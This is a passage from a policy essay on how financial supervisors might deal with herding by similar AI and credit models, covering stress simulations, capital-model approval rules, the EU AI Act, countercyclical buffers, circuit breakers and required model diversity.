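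Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority conduct AI-specific stress tests, and accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. In a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation and described two pieces of work. The Bank is analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets. It is also working with foreign counterparts to simulate the conditions in which AI agents might herd and worsen a market downturn.

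Only the simulation work concerns the feedback loop. The first kind of scenario might test whether banks could survive a collapse in the shares of AI companies. A bank could pass that test and still use a credit model that responds to every recession exactly as its competitors' models do.

The simulation work includes Project Logos, which the Bank is conducting with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will place agents built on large language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers, compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that strengthen or weaken correlated decisions. A BIS poster with the same title adds that the team will examine amplification under stress, explore ways of influencing the agents' behaviour, and produce a proof of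 concept and a report.

In June 2026 the BIS listed the project as ongoing, with no results. Its description covers how agents interpret information and respond to constraints over time, but does not mention retraining them on what happens in the simulated market. If the models stay fixed, the project will test shared reactions to the same inputs. The project deals with investment portfolios, so its findings may not carry over to lending.

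### Approval of changes to capital models

Supervisors already have one power that directly affects retraining. EU banks need permission to make material changes to their capital models, as the section on smoothing explained.

Supervisory approval can spread out model updates that lenders would otherwise make together. If all twenty lenders apply after the same bad winter and the supervisor can review five applications a quarter, the last five will change their models a year after the winter. This works like staggered retraining, with the advantage that no lender can update before its turn. The supervisor could also see from twenty similar applications in one quarter that the models are changing in similar ways.

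The rules help less than this suggests, because they treat increases and decreases in risk-weighted assets differently. Under an EU regulation of 2014, a model change is material if it lowers a bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit risk by at least 1.5%, or the risk-weighted assets covered by the model by at least 15%. Increases have no matching threshold. Some kinds of change are material whatever their effect, but a routine update that raises PDs in a recession may need only a notification, while a later update that lowers them again may need permission.

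Regulators have a good reason for this asymmetry, since banks are tempted to understate risk, but it could strengthen the feedback loop. In the standard example, lenders' caution causes defaults totaling 8 percentage points over all quarters. If lenders could raise their estimates freely but had to wait four quarters for permission to begin lowering them, the total would rise to about 15. The calculation exaggerates the problem, because banks must base the level of these PDs on a long-run average and may use a different model to decide on loans. A supervisor could still reduce the problem by promising to decide quickly on requests to lower estimates after a recession.

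### Model-risk guidance

Other rules concern how banks manage the risk that a model is wrong. In the United States, the standard guidance from 2011 was SR 11-7. Regulators revised it in April 2026 as SR 26-2 and excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to Better Markets. For tools it does not cover, the new guidance directs banks to their broader risk-management practices, according to MSP Advisory. A conventional machine-learning model that estimates PDs would presumably still be covered, but an AI agent that trades on news would not.

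British guidance has no such exclusion. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published model-risk principles for banks in 2023 (SS1/23). Breeden says the principles are not specific to any technology, but that the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI. The PRA has since discussed independent validation, monitoring and overfitting with banks' chief risk officers, and plans to build on the principles. According to MSP Advisory, Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in 2027, also covers machine learning and identifies self-learning models as an emerging concern.

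All this guidance concerns risk to the firm that uses a model. A bank could follow it without considering how many competitors will retrain on the same data in the same month. Supervisors could require banks to consider this without asking them to reveal anything about their competitors. For example, they could require a lender to show how its loan book would perform if every other lender tightened as much as it did.

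The FSB's practices for firms constrain them even less. The FSB offered the practices in June as a "menu" of twelve, and staff told an outreach event in July that they were not meant to set an international standard, according to the slides for FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The final version appeared on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists four practices on governance and eight on managing AI systems from selection to monitoring. They include considering concentration among suppliers and testing systems regularly. As DIGIT summarises them, none of the twelve covers whether a firm's models will react in the same way as other firms' models.

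### The AI Act's clause on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act mentions feedback loops by name. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud.

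This clause suits the case of a lender that refuses everyone with an irregular income and so never learns that most of them would have repaid, but it is poorly suited to the economic cycle. If twenty lenders correctly predict that defaults will rise, and cause more defaults by tightening credit at the same time, their models' outputs need not be biased in any ordinary sense, and each developer controls only one system. The credit category also covers only natural persons, so it excludes loans to companies and share trading.

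It is also unclear how far the clause applies to lenders that retrain in the usual way. A model that adjusts itself after every repayment plainly continues to learn, but a lender that replaces its model every quarter with a newly trained and tested version could argue that neither version learns after release.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty would apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that developers need were not ready.

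### Rules for critical suppliers

When many lenders rely on one supplier, supervising the supplier may be more effective than supervising its clients. Britain has created a regime for "critical third parties", whose failure or disruption could threaten the financial system. The Treasury decides which companies it covers. When Breeden wrote to the committee in April 2026, the regime's rules were more than a year old and the Treasury had not designated any companies. Bruce reported for Reuters that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained of powers "sitting unused", and that a minister expected the first decisions that year.

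The EU moved faster, naming 19 critical technology suppliers under DORA in November 2025. But the following month, Cecchetti and colleagues noted in a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's advisers that DORA aims to keep services running and covers these suppliers only for cloud computing. It does not address the systemic risks that suppliers may create in other ways.

A supplier's services can run without interruption while its model makes twenty lenders too cautious. Rules to address the feedback loop would need to give suppliers different duties, such as telling supervisors before a major update or releasing it in phases. Financial authorities may not have the power to impose these duties. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that most AI providers are outside the EU and are not financial institutions, which puts them beyond the reach of the authorities responsible for EU financial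 stability.

### Tools that offset the loop

Authorities can also offset the models' effects without changing the models. Some tools weaken the feedback, while others delay it or limit the damage.

| Tool | What it changes | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the countercyclical buffer | Capital that banks must hold | Lowers g where capital limits lending |
| Public loan guarantees | Lender's loss in a default | Lower g |
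| Central bank purchases | Price effect of funds' sales | Lower g in markets |
| Central bank loans | Need to sell assets for cash | Lower g where sales are forced |
| Trading halts | Timing of trades | Pause the loop |
| Higher permanent capital requirements | Losses a bank can survive | Mostly limit the consequences |

Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that existing tools are probably enough to keep the financial system resilient as AI spreads, although authorities may need to recalibrate them. But a few paragraphs later they write that model uniformity, among other risks, may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework for bank capital and liquidity. Higher capital and liquidity requirements would help banks survive a downturn that similar models had deepened, but wouldn't stop the models from deepening it.

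### The countercyclical capital buffer

The countercyclical buffer comes closest to a remedy for the feedback loop in bank lending. When credit is growing fast, regulators require banks to build up extra capital, usually up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. They remove the requirement in a downturn.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of the large-company loans described earlier. It must hold capital of 10.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a countercyclical buffer of 2.5%, and it holds exactly 13%. If a recession doubles every PD and the regulator keeps the buffer, the bank must raise capital or shrink its loans by about 20%, as before. If the regulator releases the buffer, the bank needs to shrink its loans by less than 1%. If the buffer had been only 1 point, the bank would still have to shrink its loans by 12% after the release.

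A release can therefore offset a large rise in estimated risk, but only if the regulator built a large buffer beforehand and recognises the downturn in time. A release doesn't change the bank's opinion of its borrowers. If capital requirements contribute 0.3 of a loop gain g of 0.5 and lenders' own caution contributes 0.2, a perfect release would lower g to 0.2. After a one-quarter shock of 2 points, the total defaults that lenders cause would fall from 2 points to 0.5. Fintech lenders that sell their loans to investors would get no direct benefit, and neither would funds, because the buffer applies to banks.

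Evidence that such buffers sustain lending comes mainly from Spain, which from 2000 required banks to set aside extra provisions in good years and let them draw on these in bad years. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues found in a 2017 study that banks with more of these provisions cut credit to firms less after 2008. An extra percentage point of capital buffer was associated with 9 percentage points more credit to a firm and a higher chance that the firm survived and kept its employees. The survival results also bear on the link between lost credit and later distress, which most research on capital requirements leaves out.

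In March 2020 the Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero. It estimated that this could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, which was a measure of capacity rather than actual lending. Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues later found that euro-area banks with little capital above their required buffers lent less to firms during the pandemic than banks with more room. Banks appeared reluctant to use buffers that regulators had not formally removed, which supports releasing them openly. But governments were also guaranteeing loans and central banks were providing cheap funding, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one measure.

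Loan guarantees can also offset lenders' own caution. In the earlier example, a lender should raise its charge for expected losses from $90 to $360 when a borrower's PD goes from 2% to 8%. If the government covers 80% of any loss, the $360 charge falls to $72. The lender can then afford to lend even if its model is right to predict more defaults. Taxpayers bear the rest of the loss, which is large if the model was right.

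### Central bank money and trading halts

Central banks can act within hours, which suits markets better than slower changes in capital requirements. They can buy assets or lend to a solvent firm that has run short of cash. When models drive the selling, a loan helps a fund that has to meet a margin call, but not the fund in the earlier example, which must sell half its shares because the typical daily price move has doubled. Asset purchases can help that fund because they may keep prices from moving further and so prevent the next round of sales.

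Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that central banks may need to lend much faster and to a wider range of institutions, perhaps with AI helping to run the lending at speeds people can't match. They cite a facility the Bank of England opened in January 2025 for firms other than banks. But funds that expect faster rescue may borrow more in calm times, which makes the next forced sale larger.

A circuit breaker halts trading when a price crosses a set threshold. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index during a day stops trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. A halt gives people time to discover that a report was false or an algorithm faulty. If the bad news is real, the models are unchanged and selling resumes when the market reopens.

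Trading halts can also speed up the sales they are meant to slow. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research showing that volatility rises sharply as prices approach the threshold for a halt, which makes the halt more likely. AI traders that had learned this pattern could try to sell before the others. They favour wider and more frequent use of circuit breakers, but warn that badly designed ones could drive trading to other countries.

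Breeden also raised, as a question for research, whether guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. This is a difficult question. Stopping all trading would leave investors who need cash unable to get it. Switching off only the AI systems might remove most of the buyers along with the sellers, much as firms that normally stood ready to trade withdrew in August 2007. Someone would also have to decide within minutes whether the models were faulty or responding correctly to terrible news.

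For runs on investment funds, charging investors who leave may work better than a halt. In Anand and colleagues' simulated fund, paying out $1 early meant selling assets worth $1.25, at the expense of those who stayed. If the fund paid each leaver $0.80 instead, it would need to sell only that person's fair share of the assets, worth $1. A successful fund would then pay $2 to everyone who stayed, however many left, so nobody would need to leave just because others might. Real funds can use a version of this called swing pricing. It would not correct overly pessimistic forecasts that investors' models had learned from a series of defaults, and the fair charge is hard to determine in a panic.

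### Requiring diversity

If similar models are the problem, supervisors could require lenders to use different ones. Few lenders would willingly give up the best model, for the reasons given in the section on model diversity. A supervisor who assigned models would have to justify giving some banks a worse one, both to those banks and to the sound borrowers they refused as a result.

Such a rule could even reduce variety. Large banks can afford to build their own models, while small ones usually buy them. Better Markets warns that AI already favours the largest institutions and that the loss of community banks would make the financial system less diverse. If a small bank had to develop an original model to stay in business, it might sell itself to a large bank instead.

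A charge for similarity would be less intrusive. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that supervisors could raise a bank's capital requirement if they consider its use or oversight of AI imprudent. A supervisor with results from a common test could also charge banks for resembling one another, though Cecchetti and colleagues don't propose this. Banks would then weigh the accuracy of a popular model against the charge for sharing it. Supervisors would have to set the charge in calm times and hold or lower it in a recession, since raising it then would itself be procyclical. The charge could also be unfair, since a bank could face a higher one only because its competitors had copied it.

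### Acting now or waiting

GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, told the FSB to keep its approach flexible and not to let the practices or case studies become prescriptive requirements. Better Markets instead wants national authorities to turn the practices into supervisory expectations "with teeth", because it fears that if they are voluntary, a firm can choose the ones it already follows. Both accept that AI can bring benefits and that failing to adopt it can also create risks.

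The evidence so far gives some support for waiting before imposing rules. In April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, according to Breeden, although it expected the risks to increase, potentially rapidly. A premature rule might also keep in use methods that better ones would soon have replaced. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend phasing in regulation for this reason.

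Similar models may look harmless, or even stabilising, until a shock reaches all of them, so supervisors who wait for proof might get it only from a recession that has already done the damage. This supports acting early, but the case is much stronger for measurement than for requiring firms to use different models. A register or common test takes some staff time, and a supervisor can drop it if the results are not useful. Required diversity would impose losses on banks and borrowers every year to prevent harm whose size nobody has measured.

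### When supervisors use the same models

Supervisors are adopting AI too. Breeden told the committee that the Bank of England uses it for forecasting and has given staff commercial AI assistants, and that the PRA is exploring language models for extracting data and answering queries. Cecchetti and colleagues think authorities have little choice. They describe an "arms race" in which a supervisor with conventional tools would be "blind to emerging risks" from the systems firms use.

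An authority that relies on the same models as the banks may share their mistakes just when it needs to correct them. In the storm example, each model has a 30% chance of a false alarm. If the banks all use one model and the central bank uses another with independent errors, both will be wrong only 9% of the time, compared with 30% if they share a model. The central bank can then tell the banks they are overreacting in most of the cases where they do.

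Cecchetti and colleagues would prefer supervisors to develop their own AI systems instead of relying on commercial ones. They also recommend that European authorities pool their resources, because developing these systems is expensive and supervisors must compete with banks and hedge funds for specialists. Pooling would make a good independent system more affordable, but many countries' supervisors would then use the same one. Authorities could share data and computing power while keeping separate models, though this would save less money.
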